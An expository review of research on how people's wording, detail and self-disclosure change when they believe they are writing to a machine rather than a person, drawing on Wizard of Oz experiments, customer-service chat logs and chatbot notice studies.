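# How people change what they say when they know they are talking to a machine

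## What can change when the listener is a machine, and how is it measured?

People simplify their language for children, change it in other ways for foreigners, and adjust it for machines too. Chatbots and other AI systems now take many of the questions that used to go to clerks, nurses and helpline volunteers, so it matters how people change their messages when they expect a machine to read them. Research on this began with the typed database systems of the 1980s and now draws on linguistics, psychology, customer service and medicine.

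Keyword style means writing to a machine as one would to a search engine, in a few content words instead of full sentences. *More Than a Bot?* (Gnewuch, Morana and colleagues, 2023) illustrates it with a customer who might write "Hello, I just received my monthly bill, but it must be wrong" and then "Can you help me?" to a person, but only "wrong bill" to a chatbot.

The short version drops fourteen of the sixteen words but keeps the complaint. It loses the greeting, the grammar and the request for help. It also loses two details, that the bill is monthly and has just arrived, which the company could use to identify the bill. Neither version gives the amount or explains what is wrong with it, so a clerk with the long message would still have to ask most of the questions that the short one leaves open.

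### Wording, detail and candour

The bill example mixes three outcomes that are better treated separately. Wording covers length, grammar and politeness. Detail is the number of relevant facts in an account. Candour is the willingness to state facts that are embarrassing, stigmatised or risky to admit. Studies often measure one and draw conclusions about another, most commonly by assuming that a shorter message is less informative.

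Wording, detail and candour can vary independently. A customer who types "wrong bill, charged twice for roaming, 84 euros" uses half as many words as the courteous version but gives three facts that it lacks. Another customer might send a long, polite letter asking for more time to pay, with the correct date, amount and contract number, but blame a delay at the bank when the real reason is gambling.

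Real messages can also differ in style while carrying about the same information. In *Mind the Gap*, Zhang and Yu (2025) compared customers' messages to human agents with customers' messages to chatbots built on large language models. The messages to humans scored 14.5% higher on politeness and 5.3% higher on grammar. Informativeness, meaning actionable or detailed information that helps to resolve the issue, differed by half a percent, too little to distinguish from chance. They illustrate the contrast with a request for help with a trip to Paris, which a language model cut from 21 words to five while keeping the destination, the month and both things the traveller wants: "paris next month. flights hotels?"

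Researchers use "disclosure" in two senses. In *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, Xu, Dai and Yan (2026) use it to mean a company revealing that the voice on the phone belongs to a chatbot. In *Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?*, it means patients revealing information about their health. From here on, "identity notice" means a statement telling users that they are dealing with an AI, and "self-disclosure" means a person revealing something personal to the other party. Gnewuch and colleagues study a related notice, the human-involvement notice, which tells chatbot users that a person may read or answer their messages.

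Self-disclosure is also broader than candour. *Personally speaking* defines it as "the voluntary act of sharing information about oneself", so it includes naming a favourite film, which takes no candour, as well as admitting to a drinking problem.

### Belief, behaviour and channel

Shorter messages to a chatbot can have several causes. One is partner belief, meaning whether a person thinks they are talking to a human or a machine, regardless of which it really is. Another is the partner's behavior, since people match the length, tone and openness of the replies they get. A third is the channel, since people express the same complaint differently in a typed chat, by voice and face to face.

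In *Wizard of Oz Studies*, a paper from the early 1990s on typed dialogue with computers, Dahlbäck, Jönsson and Ahrenberg treated users' beliefs about the listener, the system's language and the keyboard as separate influences on what users say. They asked whether people would feel any need to be polite to a computer. They observed that users adapt to the system's language, and concluded that recordings of people using existing systems were of limited value for designing the next generation. They also expected the keyboard itself to change language, because people who type tend to pack information into little space.

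When researchers compare chatbot logs with human chat logs, several things differ at once. The customer knows or guesses whether a person or a machine is answering. The chatbot writes differently from a clerk, starting with its greeting. The two services may run in different windows or on different devices, or one may be by phone. The customers may also differ, if people with simple problems accept the chatbot and people with difficult ones wait for a human.

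Zhang and Yu avoid some of this. Both of their logs consist of chat messages, and they looked at the stage where customers explain what they want, when the partner has had little time to influence the wording. But the customers were not randomly assigned to a human or a chatbot. Zhang and Yu suggest that users write bluntly to chatbots because they think of them as less socially sensitive or less able to grasp nuance. That may well be right, but the logs don't record what users believed.

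### How researchers isolate belief

To isolate the effect of belief, a researcher has to keep the partner and the channel the same and change only what people think they are talking to. The classic tool is the Wizard of Oz study, in which researchers tell people they are talking to a machine while a hidden human answers. The name comes from the story in which the wizard turns out to be an ordinary man behind a screen, as *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025) recounts.

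Convincing participants that they are talking to a machine takes work, because people type slowly, misspell words and answer the same question inconsistently, and any of these could reveal the hidden human, or "wizard". Dahlbäck and colleagues built a program that let their wizard choose replies from menus holding about 40 pages of ready-made text, and immediately send a "wait" message while looking for the answer. For some applications they ran 20 to 40 pilot studies before they were satisfied. They interviewed every participant afterwards, and in a series of 60 dialogues two people voiced suspicions.

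A Wizard of Oz study records only how people write to a supposed machine, so it needs a comparison with how they write to a person. Dahlbäck and colleagues collected both kinds of dialogue in the same series. Their participants asked about used cars or Greek holidays, and in 30 of the 60 dialogues they knew that a person was answering. If the wizard answers the same way in both conditions, a difference in how participants write suggests an effect of their belief about who is answering. With ten people for each combination of system and belief, though, only fairly large differences would show.

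Fraser and Gilbert (1991), in *Simulating speech systems*, reviewed the method and its confounding factors and objected to deceiving participants. Dahlbäck and colleagues replied that asking people to pretend they were talking to a machine would not work, because some of the differences are in habits people have little conscious control over, such as pronoun use. They explained the deception to each participant afterwards and offered to destroy the recording.

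They also conceded that participants play a role, which is a more serious weakness for studying detail and candour than for studying wording. Someone who only pretends to buy a holiday may stop asking questions sooner than a real buyer would, even if they use pronouns as usual. Invented problems are also a poor test of what people will admit about real ones, but when the team considered simulating a tax adviser, they found that people were unwilling to bring their own tax planning into an experiment.

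Language models can now take the wizard's place, and *On LLM Wizards* (2024) examines this option for studies too large or costly for human wizards. Language models also make the reverse deception possible, in which people believe that a human wrote a machine's words. Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026) used both deceptions in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*. Students in Germany answered eight personal questions in writing and, after each answer, read a partner's reply to the same question. Human volunteers had written some of the replies in advance, and a language model had written the rest. The researchers could present the partner as a human or as an AI, whichever replies a participant got.

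The label alone changed how much people wrote, with an average of 181.78 words when they thought their partner was an AI and 198.37 when they thought it was human, but their self-disclosure scores hardly differed. Among people who believed their partner was human, those who read the language model's replies, which were the more personal ones, scored higher on self-disclosure themselves (34.80 against 33.26) but wrote the same amount. This difference in self-disclosure only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.049) and came from an exploratory analysis, so it needs repeating. The design also prevents the partner from reacting to what a participant has written or asking about a missing fact, because the replies are prepared in advance.

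A label saying that a partner is human or a machine works only if people believe it. The partner's behaviour can override the label, or lead people to form a belief when there is no label. *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026) reports a game in which partners exchanged descriptions. Only 12% of participants thought the language model GPT-5 was human when it ran with its default instructions. When it was also instructed to keep its descriptions very short and use analogies, 59% did, compared with 84% for real human partners. So if customers start to write differently after a company changes its chatbot's style, they may be responding to the style itself or to a changed belief about whether they are talking to a person. The company would have to ask them to find out which.

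In a separate check on their notices, Gnewuch and colleagues showed 120 people recorded chats and asked them to rate, from 1 to 7, whether a human had been involved. The average was 1.46 with no notice, 3.76 with a notice at the start that a human colleague might read the message, and 6.17 with a notice at the moment a colleague stepped in. Ratings after the early notice varied widely, which suggests that this notice left people with quite different beliefs.

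### The measures

Most measures of wording are simple counts. The table gives three of them for the bill messages and for Zhang and Yu's travel request. Function words, such as pronouns, conjunctions and prepositions, hold a sentence together and carry little information of their own. The function-word counts here include auxiliary verbs such as "can".

| Message | Words | Different words ÷ all words | Function words ÷ all words |
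|---|---|---|---|
| Bill, full sentences | 16 | 16/16 = 1.00 | 9/16 = 56% |
| Bill, keywords | 2 | 2/2 = 1.00 | 0/2 = 0% |
| Paris trip, full sentences | 21 | 20/21 = 0.95 | 8/21 = 38% |
| Paris trip, keywords | 5 | 5/5 = 1.00 | 0/5 = 0% |

**Words per message** depends partly on where people press Enter. A customer who sends "hello", "wrong bill" and "mobile contract" as three messages averages 1.7 words per message, but would average five if they sent the same words in one message.

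**The ratio of different words to all words** is a common measure of vocabulary range, but it is misleading for short messages. Words like "to" and "the" soon recur, so the ratio tends to fall as a text gets longer. This is why the keyword version of the Paris request scores higher than the full one. Zhang and Yu, who used ratings for vocabulary instead, give the full request 3 out of 5 and the keyword version 1. The ratio is only fair for comparing texts of about the same length.

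**The share of function words** tracks keyword style more closely, and it is zero in both short messages. Results vary a little with the word list (if the list includes "just", the bill message has ten function words instead of nine). In Gnewuch and colleagues' field experiment, customers who saw no notice of human involvement averaged 7.12 words per message, with a function-word share of about 35%.

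Politeness is harder to count. *Cooking Up Politeness in Human-AI Information Seeking Dialogue* (2026) criticises studies that measure it only by markers such as "please". Counting these markers would miss a polite request like "Can you help me?" and include "Answer the question, please", which may not be polite.

Counting words is even riskier as a way to measure self-disclosure. Kleinert and colleagues' score is the percentage of words that refer to the self, to emotions or to social life. "I cry when my family talk" scores 83%, since five of its six words qualify. "I drink a bottle of vodka daily" is harder to tell a stranger but scores only 14%, because "I" is the only word that counts. The score picks up personal talk but can miss candour entirely. Other studies, according to *Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?*, rely on people's reported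 fear of self-disclosure, on impression management (adjusting what one says to look good to others), or on ratings of how willing people seem to share private information. None of these measures establishes whether a person left something out, which requires an independent record of the truth.

The most useful measure of detail is a rating of how well an account supports a particular decision. Zhang and Yu used a general version, in which a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored each message's informativeness from 1 to 5. The University of Würzburg's *Medical Information Provided to AI Is Often Incomplete* (2026) describes a more specific version, from an experiment that rated how suitable symptom reports were for deciding how urgently someone needs care. Suppose two nurses grade headache reports for that purpose. "My head has been hurting, I've had a lot on at work, slept badly, and the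 weather has been awful all week" might get a 1 and a 2, averaging 1.5. "Sudden headache, worst ever, stiff neck" might get a 4 and a 5, averaging 4.5, even though it has only 6 words and the first report has 22.

Averages can still hide the cases that matter most. If one report in fifty leaves out the stiff neck and its rating drops from 4.5 to 2.5, the average for all fifty falls by only 0.04. When leaving out one fact could lead to serious harm, researchers also need to count how often reports omit it.

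## How do messages to machines differ from messages to people?

In comparisons of real conversations, people usually write more plainly to machines than to one another, with fewer polite phrases and looser sentences. The size of the difference depends on the machine and on what the researchers count. Comparisons from before 2025 involve chatbots that understood language much less well than today's, so they are mainly of historical interest.

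### Before language models

Hill, Ford and Farreras (2015), in *A comparison between human–human online conversations and human–chatbot conversations*, compared 100 instant-message conversations between people to 100 chats with Cleverbot, a chatbot that people mostly used for fun. People sent Cleverbot more messages than they sent each other, but the messages were shorter, with a narrower vocabulary and more swearing.

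Hewitt and Beaver (2020), in *A Case Study of User Communication Styles with Customer Service Agents*, objected that Hill and colleagues had compared two sets of conversations from unrelated settings. Someone who messages a friend about dinner has a reason to write and a friendship to look after, while someone trying out Cleverbot may swear just to see how it responds. These differences could produce everything Hill and colleagues found, even if people didn't care whether a machine was answering.

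Hewitt and Beaver's own comparison is limited to one financial company, whose customers used live chat and a virtual agent for the same purposes. The virtual agent was a customer-service chatbot that answered common questions, handled requests to waive fees and passed other cases to staff. Users saw a notice at the start identifying what they were talking to. The comparison covers 16,794 live chats and 27,674 conversations with the virtual agent, of which 8,324 moved on to a human. The last two columns of the table cover the customers who moved to a human.

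| | Live chat, 2017 | Virtual agent only, 2020 | Movers, to the virtual agent, 2020 | Movers, to a human, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words per conversation | 68.8 | 27.9 | 32.5 | 82.5 |
| Words per turn | 14.3 | 9.1 | 8.1 | 12.5 |
| Words per typed turn (calculated) | 14.3 | 11.6 | 10.1 | 12.5 |
| Misspelled words | 4.2% | 2.0% | 1.6% | 4.6% |
| Thanks per 100 turns | 20 | 5 | 1 | 11 |
| "You" and similar per 100 turns | 31 | 13 | 8 | 30 |

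People wrote about two and a half times as much per conversation to a human as to the virtual agent. Much of that difference may come from the difficulty of the problems rather than the wording, because the "virtual agent only" column leaves out every conversation that the virtual agent had to pass on, which left it with the easier problems.

Turns averaged 14.3 words with people and 9.1 with the virtual agent, but clicks account for nearly half of that gap. Users of the virtual agent could click on suggested replies, and the 9.1 includes the text of those links. Without the links, customers typed 23.7 words per conversation. Counting each click as one word brings the total to 24.7, so there was about one click per conversation. The average conversation had three turns, which leaves about two typed turns of 11.6 words each.

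The remaining difference may still be an overestimate, because it also depends on how people split their messages. Hewitt and Beaver joined consecutive live-chat messages into one turn, but the virtual agent replied to every message, so a request sent to it in three pieces counted as three short turns.

The difference in years is another weakness, since people may have changed how they type between 2017 and 2020. The customers who moved from the virtual agent to a human provide a partial check, because they wrote to both in the same session. Their turns grew from 8.1 words (about 10 if clicks are excluded) to 12.5, and they thanked the human far more often. The order may explain some of this, though. The human always came second, when customers had to explain again a problem that the virtual agent hadn't solved, and people tend to say thank you at the end of a conversation. The change in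 pronouns is harder to attribute to the order. Customers addressed the human as "you" almost four times as often as the virtual agent, but used "I" and other first-person pronouns slightly less with the human.

In other companies' logs too, differences in wording probably partly reflect differences in the type of problem. Astvansh (2025), in *Insights from Customers’ Chats with Bots and Human Agents*, analysed nearly 500,000 chats at an American shoe retailer from 2020 and 2021. Shipping and payment were topics in the human agents' messages but not in the chatbot's. Astvansh concludes that customers prefer a human when they want detailed or sensitive information, but the chatbot was a basic question-and-answer program and may have had little to offer on those topics. Either way, the human agents end up with different problems, and some of these take more explaining, as a double charge does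 compared with a coupon code.

### First messages to a language model

Zhang and Yu's comparison of customers' opening requests is a better guide to current systems because its chatbot uses a large language model. Messages to human agents scored 14.5% higher on politeness, 5.3% higher on grammar and 1.4% higher on range of vocabulary. Informativeness, clarity and strength of emotion did not differ significantly.

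Even the two larger gaps are modest on a scale from 1 to 5. If messages to the chatbot averaged 3.0 for both politeness and grammar, messages to human agents would average about 3.4 for politeness and 3.2 for grammar. Zhang and Yu also describe messages to the chatbot as shorter, but length is not one of the six qualities in their table, so their study is not evidence that people write less to a language model.

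The lower grammar scores for messages to the machine seem to conflict with Hewitt and Beaver's spelling data from five years earlier. In 2020, customers misspelled words about half as often when writing to the virtual agent as when writing to a human, which Hewitt and Beaver read as a sign of care. Link text contains none of the customers' own mistakes, but it can't explain the lower misspelling rate, because removing it raises the rate only from 2.0% to about 2.3%.

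Keyword style could produce both results by making customers look more careful on one measure and more careless on the other. "Wrong bill" passes a spell-checker, but a rater looking for complete sentences would mark it down.

The machines have also changed since 2020, when a customer had reason to fear that a virtual agent would not recognise "statment". Language models usually understand text with typing errors, so people who write to them have less reason to correct their mistakes. The spell-checker may also explain part of the difference, because it counted as an error any word missing from both its dictionary and a list of the company's products. That would include shorthand like "thx", which people may use more with a human. A count of spelling errors in Zhang and Yu's messages would help to decide between these explanations, but the researchers can't release the messages for privacy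 reasons.

### What the difference does to a chatbot

Companies often train customer-service chatbots on old conversations between customers and staff. Hewitt and Beaver began their study because virtual agents trained this way sometimes had surprising gaps in understanding once real customers used them. Zhang and Yu tested how much the difference between messages to people and messages to chatbots matters. They trained a small language model, Mistral-7B, to recognise what a customer wanted, using 13,000 first messages to human agents, and then measured its accuracy on 1,357 messages from customers to chatbots.

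To add variety, the researchers had another language model rewrite the training messages in two styles, one blunt and ungrammatical, the other formal and elaborate. Training on the originals and both rewrites raised accuracy by a relative 2.9% compared with training on the originals alone. An accuracy of 80%, for example, would rise to about 82.3%, or about 31 more correct out of the 1,357 messages.

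Training only on the blunt rewrites lowered accuracy by 2.6%, even though the test messages were blunter than usual. Training only on the formal rewrites lowered it by 1.8%. Zhang and Yu conclude that a model needs training on a range of styles, not just the one users are expected to write in.

That is plausible, but the mixed set was three times as large as the others, so some of its advantage may come from its size. A model trained only on the blunt rewrites was also learning from an exaggerated version of how people write to chatbots. The rewrites scored 15.8% below the originals on grammar, while real messages to chatbots score only about 5% below messages to humans.

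Zhang and Yu also tried leaving the model unchanged and rewriting customers' messages to resemble messages to a human. This lowered accuracy by 1.9%. They suspect that rewriting removed small cues to what the customer wanted, or added unnatural phrases. So rewriting a blunt message before passing it to a chatbot may do more harm than leaving it blunt. Hewitt and Beaver had already advised designers to include keyword searches in the training data.

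### Courtesy, bluntness and swearing

*Out of sync* (Nixon, Choi and colleagues, 2026) compared what the same students wrote to humans and to an AI in the same group chat. Most other comparisons involve different people, or different services, on each side. Over five weeks, 48 students in 17 teams solved problems with an AI teammate called Alex Ivy, which decided when to join in. The students used fewer words of agreement, less social language and fewer exclamation marks when replying to Alex Ivy than when replying to each other.

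What Alex Ivy wrote may explain some of this. In nine teams its job was to challenge quick agreement, often with "what if" questions. "Yeah, great!" is a natural reply to a classmate's suggestion but an odd one to a question about what might go wrong. In the other eight teams Alex Ivy encouraged quieter members, and students used more social language towards it, though with so few teams this could be chance (p = 0.095). The difference was there from the first session and did not grow.

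The largest recent set of conversations includes no messages to people for comparison. *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 249,834 conversations from the website of Anthropic's chatbot Claude, all from two weeks in April and May 2026. A language model labelled the user's tone as blunt in 81.5% of the conversations, neutral in 11.6%, polite in 5.6%, rude in 0.9% and deferential in 0.4%.

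The 81.5% figure is less dramatic than it sounds. "Blunt" meant bare requests with no softening and no acknowledgement of the AI's answers, while "neutral" meant a matter-of-fact tone without "please" or "thank you". Many messages would fit both descriptions, such as "Shorten the second paragraph", which would also be an ordinary message to a colleague while editing a document. Without a matching set of messages between colleagues, nobody can tell how much of the bluntness is due to writing to an AI.

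Other studies classify politeness differently. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) rated real users of an assistant as neutral in 95.2% of cases and polite in 4.7%. Courtesy is similarly rare in the Claude data, but most conversations without it are labelled "blunt" there rather than neutral. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) reports a higher figure, with words such as "please", "thank you" or an apology in 19.9% of people's turns to AI agents, but it counts turns rather than conversations, so the percentages aren't directly comparable. Of 30 people who cooked with a chat assistant's help, 16 kept courtesies to a minimum and often moved on with just "next". The most courteous of the 30 thanked, complimented and even apologised to the assistant, but never wrote "please".

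These figures also matter for how companies test their chatbots. Many tests use a language model to play the customer, but language models are much politer than people, so the tests include few curt messages like "next". In *Lost in Simulation*, the simulated users included courtesies in 39.2% of their turns, about twice the human rate. In *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations*, they were polite 99.8% of the time.

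Outright hostility seems to depend on the setting. Hill and colleagues found more swearing at Cleverbot than between people, but Hewitt and Beaver found almost none at the virtual agent and only a little in live chat. They suggest that people behave better in a professional setting. Only 0.9% of the conversations with Claude were rude, which also suggests that the swearing at Cleverbot was not typical of how people treat machines.

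Wording can also affect the answer. *Cooking Up Politeness in Human-AI Information Seeking Dialogue* compared several styles of request in 18,000 simulated cooking conversations, with language models playing both the cook and the assistant. Engaged cooks got replies up to 90% longer than terse cooks did, with up to 38% more pieces of information, though less information per word. The engaged style was based on people who ask a lot of questions, so the extra information is not simply due to politeness.

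### Do people adapt to a machine as they do to a person?

People in conversation tend to pick up each other's words, but they might do this less with a language model if they treated it as a mere tool. Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, measured this in ChatGPT conversations by taking how often people use a type of word just after their partner has used it and subtracting how often they use it in general. For example, if people use a negative word such as "not" in 30% of their replies overall, but in 38% of their replies to messages that contain one, the score is 0.38 − 0.30 = 0.08. This is about what Blevins found for negative words among ChatGPT's users.

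ChatGPT's users had an average adaptation score of 0.035 across several types of function words, compared with 0.036 for people in a collection of everyday conversations and about 0.02 for people in technical-support chats. For common nouns, the users scored 0.141 and the other two groups scored between 0.10 and 0.13. ChatGPT itself adapted far more, scoring 0.068 for function words and 0.442 for nouns. Blevins suggests that people adapt to a machine automatically once it is fluent enough, and that earlier chatbots disrupted this habit with incoherent replies.

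This is compatible with Zhang and Yu. Blevins's score measures how far people follow their partner, and someone who types only five-word commands can still adopt the chatbot's nouns. The function-word scores are also hard to compare across settings. Unlike short messages between people, ChatGPT's long answers contain almost every type of function word. Nearly all of a user's replies therefore follow a message that contains any given type, so the subtraction comes out close to zero.

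People don't adapt to a chatbot's style in every respect. In an experiment in *Mind the Style* (2026), changing the chatbot's communication style had no significant effect on the average length of participants' messages.

### Are messages to AI getting longer?

Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, analysed conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot from April to September 2024. The number of messages users sent per conversation rose by about half, and so did the average length of their sentences.

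Most of the overall rise in sentence length came from newcomers who wrote longer sentences from the start, rather than from existing users learning to explain themselves to an AI. Hicke and Tomlinson also followed nearly 12,000 people from about the time they started using Copilot, and these people's sentences grew by only 6 to 10%. If 100 people write ten-word sentences and another 100 join who write twenty-word ones, the average goes from 10 to 15 words without anyone changing their habits.

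The newcomers may also have wanted different things from Copilot. Over the six months, the share of conversations in which people asked it to look up a simple fact fell from 62.4% to 49.2%, while the share in which they asked it to write something nearly doubled to 11.6%. Getting a useful letter of complaint takes more than the few keywords needed to find an opening time.

Hicke and Tomlinson repeated the analysis on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from people who got free access to ChatGPT in return for sharing what they wrote. There, the number of messages per conversation and the length of English sentences both fell slightly instead of rising. WildChat's users resemble Copilot's heaviest users more than its ordinary ones, and some of the conversations look like automated requests. Blevins also used WildChat, so the finding that people adapt to ChatGPT much as they do to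 each other may not hold for occasional users.

The data for all of these trends end in 2024. The Claude conversations are much more recent, but they cover only two weeks, which is too short to show a trend. In that sample, conversations about trivial, private tasks averaged 6.5 turns, while those about high-stakes tasks, such as contracts and regulatory filings, averaged 12.4. Shao and colleagues also found that people made more precise requests when the stakes were higher. So if people start to bring more serious work to an AI, their conversations will probably get longer even if their habits stay the same.

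Copilot's most active users wrote longer sentences than occasional users, but they already did so in their early conversations. A company that wants fuller messages is therefore unlikely to gain much by waiting for customers to learn.

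## Does the belief alone cause the change, and why?

The belief alone changes how people write. When the replies stay the same and only the label on the partner changes, people write less to a supposed machine than to a supposed person, and most of what they leave out seems to be social. The reasons are less certain. People may doubt that a machine will understand them, or not mind how they come across to it. They may also be saving effort, or typing as they would into a search engine.

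### The same replies under two labels

*User representations of computer systems in human-computer speech interaction* (Amalberti, Carbonell and Falzon, 1993) reports an early test with spoken conversations. Twelve people asked a remote "travel agent" about air travel. Six believed the agent was a computer and six believed it was a human operator, but the same experimenter answered everyone. Each person took part in three sessions, a week apart.

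The computer group controlled and simplified their language more than the operator group. But they also produced more utterances, and the two groups did not differ significantly in most features of sentence structure and conversation. The lack of significant differences is weak evidence that the groups spoke alike, because with six people in each, only very large differences would reach significance.

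Both groups became more concise over the three sessions. The operator group also changed how they solved the travel problems, while the computer group kept the same approach. Amalberti and colleagues attributed the differences to what people believed the agent could do. That would make sense if, for example, callers gradually left more of the planning to a human agent but kept asking a computer one question at a time.

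Ten years later, Shechtman and Horowitz (2003), in *Media Inequality in Conversation*, used no human partner in either condition. They asked 130 students to imagine that a plane crash had stranded them in the desert with twelve items, such as a mirror and a litre of water. The students ranked the items by importance and then typed a comment on each one to a partner, who replied. Some students thought the partner was a computer program and others thought it was another student in the next room, but every reply came from the same script.

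Students wrote 25% more words per comment to the supposed person than to the supposed computer, an average of 34.9 against 27.9. They also spent longer on each comment, 89.0 seconds against 71.8. Both groups averaged about 2.6 seconds per word, so the extra time seems to have gone into writing more rather than choosing each word more carefully.

The largest difference was in how students dealt with their partner. Shechtman and Horowitz counted compliments, expressions of agreement, advice, commands, questions that deferred to the partner, personal remarks such as "I'm a vegetarian", and hostile comments. Students made 11.9 of these statements per conversation when they believed their partner was a person and 2.8 when they believed it was a computer.

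These statements could account for most of the extra words. Over twelve comments, students wrote about 84 more words to the supposed person than to the computer, and made about nine more of these statements. The examples that Shechtman and Horowitz print average 8.5 words each, so nine would come to about 77 words. This estimate is rough, since the examples may not be typical and one statement could count in several categories. But it suggests that students wrote roughly as much about mirrors and water to the computer as to the supposed person. Shechtman and Horowitz had the same impression from reading the conversations, though they didn't measure it.

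Some of the social behaviour was hostile. In half of the conversations the script was bossy, with lines such as "Put it higher." Students who rated themselves as assertive made an average of nearly three hostile statements in these conversations when they thought their partner was human. When they thought it was a computer, they hardly reacted to the same lines. So people don't necessarily treat machines worse than they treat each other, and may not bother to quarrel with them.

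Shechtman and Horowitz excluded twelve students who doubted what they had heard about the partner, ten of them from the supposed-person group. Excluding doubters makes sense in a test of belief, but it weakens the experiment because the remaining groups may differ slightly in more than what they were told.

The effect of a label also varies with the task. In Kleinert and colleagues' study, students answering personal questions wrote only about 9% more when their partner was labeled human. They had nobody to persuade, so they may have had less reason to offer the advice and arguments that filled the desert conversations.

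When people talk to a real AI or a real person, their partner's replies can affect what they say more than their belief about the partner does. In *What Changes When the Interlocutor Is an AI?* (2026), people practising a foreign language spoke 18.0 words per turn to an AI and 12.1 to a person, the opposite of what the label experiments would suggest. But the conversations with the AI had a third as many turns (22.2 against 66.5), because people exchanged quick remarks with each other. If learners took half of the turns in each conversation, they spoke about 200 words to the AI and 400 to the person.

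### Do people treat computers as social actors?

In *The Media Equation* (1996), Reeves and Nass made the best-known argument that people treat machines socially. They claimed that people respond to computers and television much as they respond to other people, even when they know this makes no sense. Researchers often call this position "computers are social actors".

One of Reeves and Nass's examples is politeness. People will probably be kinder about your book if you ask their opinion than if a stranger does. Similarly, Reeves and Nass found that people rated a computer's performance more favourably when that computer asked for the rating than when a different computer did.

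Reeves and Nass based their case on 35 studies of this kind. They argued that the responses are automatic, because for most of human history anything that behaved socially was a person. People can override the responses, but doing so takes effort and is hard to keep up. Most people would deny treating a computer this way, so Reeves and Nass thought interviews and surveys could not test the idea.

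Shechtman and Horowitz presented their experiment as a challenge to this view, but the two sides mostly asked different questions. They describe the earlier method as taking a known finding about how people treat each other, replacing one of the people with a computer, and checking whether the finding still held. This method can show that people respond socially to a computer, but testing whether they respond as strongly as they would to a person requires an experiment that includes both human and computer partners.

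Reeves and Nass can explain why people make social remarks to a program at all. The students still made 2.8 of the counted statements to a supposed computer, and some people thank or even apologise to a cooking assistant. But Reeves and Nass can't easily explain why the students made four times as many of these statements to a supposed person, when the replies contained the same social cues. They also have trouble explaining why students answered the bossy script's commands with more advice and commands of their own only when they thought a person had written the script.

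Shechtman and Horowitz suggest combining the two views. The habit of responding to conversational language may produce a small amount of social behaviour towards any partner, while the wish to establish a relationship adds much more when the partner is human. They note that their data can't confirm this. The explanation would fit the finding by Nixon and colleagues that students still used some social language with their AI teammate, but much less than with each other.

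### When a person might also read the messages

Gnewuch and colleagues tested a different belief with far more people. Everyone in their field experiment knew they were writing to a chatbot, but only some knew that a person might also read their messages.

The experiment ran on the website of a multinational telecommunications company in February 2019. The chatbot introduced itself as "Lisa, an automated chatbot" and tried to match each message to a known type of request, such as cancelling a contract. If its confidence in a match was above 0.95, it sent a ready-made answer. Otherwise, the message went to an employee, who could approve the chatbot's suggested answer, edit it or write a new one. Employees stepped in during 60.8% of the chats. Before the experiment, the company had not told customers that employees were involved.

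Over two weeks, 8,966 customers were randomly given one of four versions of the chat, which included both, one or neither of two notices about human involvement. The up-front notice, a sentence in the greeting, said that a human colleague would read the message and answer it if the chatbot didn't know the answer. The step-in notice appeared when an employee took over. Without it, customers saw only that the chatbot was looking for an answer.

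| | No notice | Up-front notice | Step-in notice | Both notices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words per message | 7.12 | 8.75 | 7.21 | 8.90 |
| Share of function words | 35.0% | 39.9% | 35.7% | 39.4% |
| Employee replies per chat | 0.74 | 1.03 | 1.02 | 1.26 |
| Employee time per chat (minutes) | 0.64 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 1.05 |

The up-front notice raised the average message from 7.12 to 8.75 words, or about 23%. The share of function words also rose, which means that customers used fewer keyword-style messages and more full sentences. The averages suggest that, roughly, one of the 1.6 extra words was a function word such as "the" or "my". The rest could equally be useful facts or words like "hello" and "thanks". Gnewuch and colleagues did not measure how much detail the messages contained, so their experiment is evidence only about wording.

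The step-in notice had little effect on the average message. It could only influence what customers wrote after it appeared, and 38.5% of the customers who were meant to receive it never did, because no employee had to step in. However, after adjusting for the type of request and other factors, Gnewuch and colleagues found a small effect on style.

### More work for the employees

The notices also gave the employees more to do. With the up-front notice, they sent 39% more replies per chat and spent 38% more time on them. With both notices, the increases were 70% and 64%. Gnewuch and colleagues estimate that the extra work raised the cost of the human part of the service by 38 to 70%.

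The researchers' explanation is that the chatbot handled short, simple requests best, so it passed more messages to an employee when customers wrote longer, more natural sentences. Consistent with this, chats in which customers wrote more naturally created more work for staff.

The notices caused extra work, since customers got them at random. It is less clear whether they did so by changing how customers wrote. Customers chose how to write, and someone with a complicated problem may both write more and need an employee anyway. The step-in notice is also hard to explain this way, because it increased employees' replies by 38% but barely changed the average message. Customers who learned that a person had joined may have just kept the conversation going. The up-front notice also made customers more likely to ask for an employee, although only 3.3% of all chats contained such a request.

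The effect on workload depends heavily on the limits of 2019 chatbots. A language model can handle a full sentence at least as well as "wrong bill", so longer messages should now send fewer customers to an employee. Gnewuch and colleagues expected this effect to fade as chatbots improved. The effect on what customers write doesn't depend on the chatbot's limits in the same way, because people can care about a human reader no matter how good the software is.

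### Checks against other explanations

Gnewuch and colleagues considered several other reasons why customers might have written more. One was the wording of the up-front notice, which began "If I don't know the answer" and might have suggested that the chatbot was not very good. In a separate experiment with 410 people, they compared that wording with the neutral phrase "If the situation requires" and found no significant difference in how people wrote.

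The employees had the same training and ready-made replies in every version, and their behaviour didn't differ systematically between versions. This makes it less likely that employees wrote differently when customers knew about them and that customers copied their style. The results also stayed much the same after adjusting for how similar the employees' messages were to the chatbot's.

Another possibility was that customers who saw no notice gave up earlier, before they had to explain their problem properly. Gnewuch and colleagues read every chat and rated how fully it had solved the problem on a scale from 1 to 5. The ratings did not differ between the versions.

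A further check gives weaker evidence that the step-in notice changed how customers wrote. The more often they saw the notice, the more natural their style was, but the natural style could have caused the extra notices. The chatbot was more likely to pass on messages written in a natural style, and the notice appeared each time an employee stepped in.

### Did they want to make a good impression?

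Gnewuch and colleagues thought the notices worked through impression management. People who know that an employee may be reading write a proper sentence, because typing "wrong bill" might seem rude. To test this, they ran an online experiment in which 288 people had to ask about an unexpectedly high phone bill. The participants thought they were trying out a telecommunications company's new customer service platform.

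This time a chatbot sent all of the replies, and a 50-second pause made it seem as if a person had stepped in. Afterwards, participants rated from 1 to 7 how concerned they had been about the impression they made.

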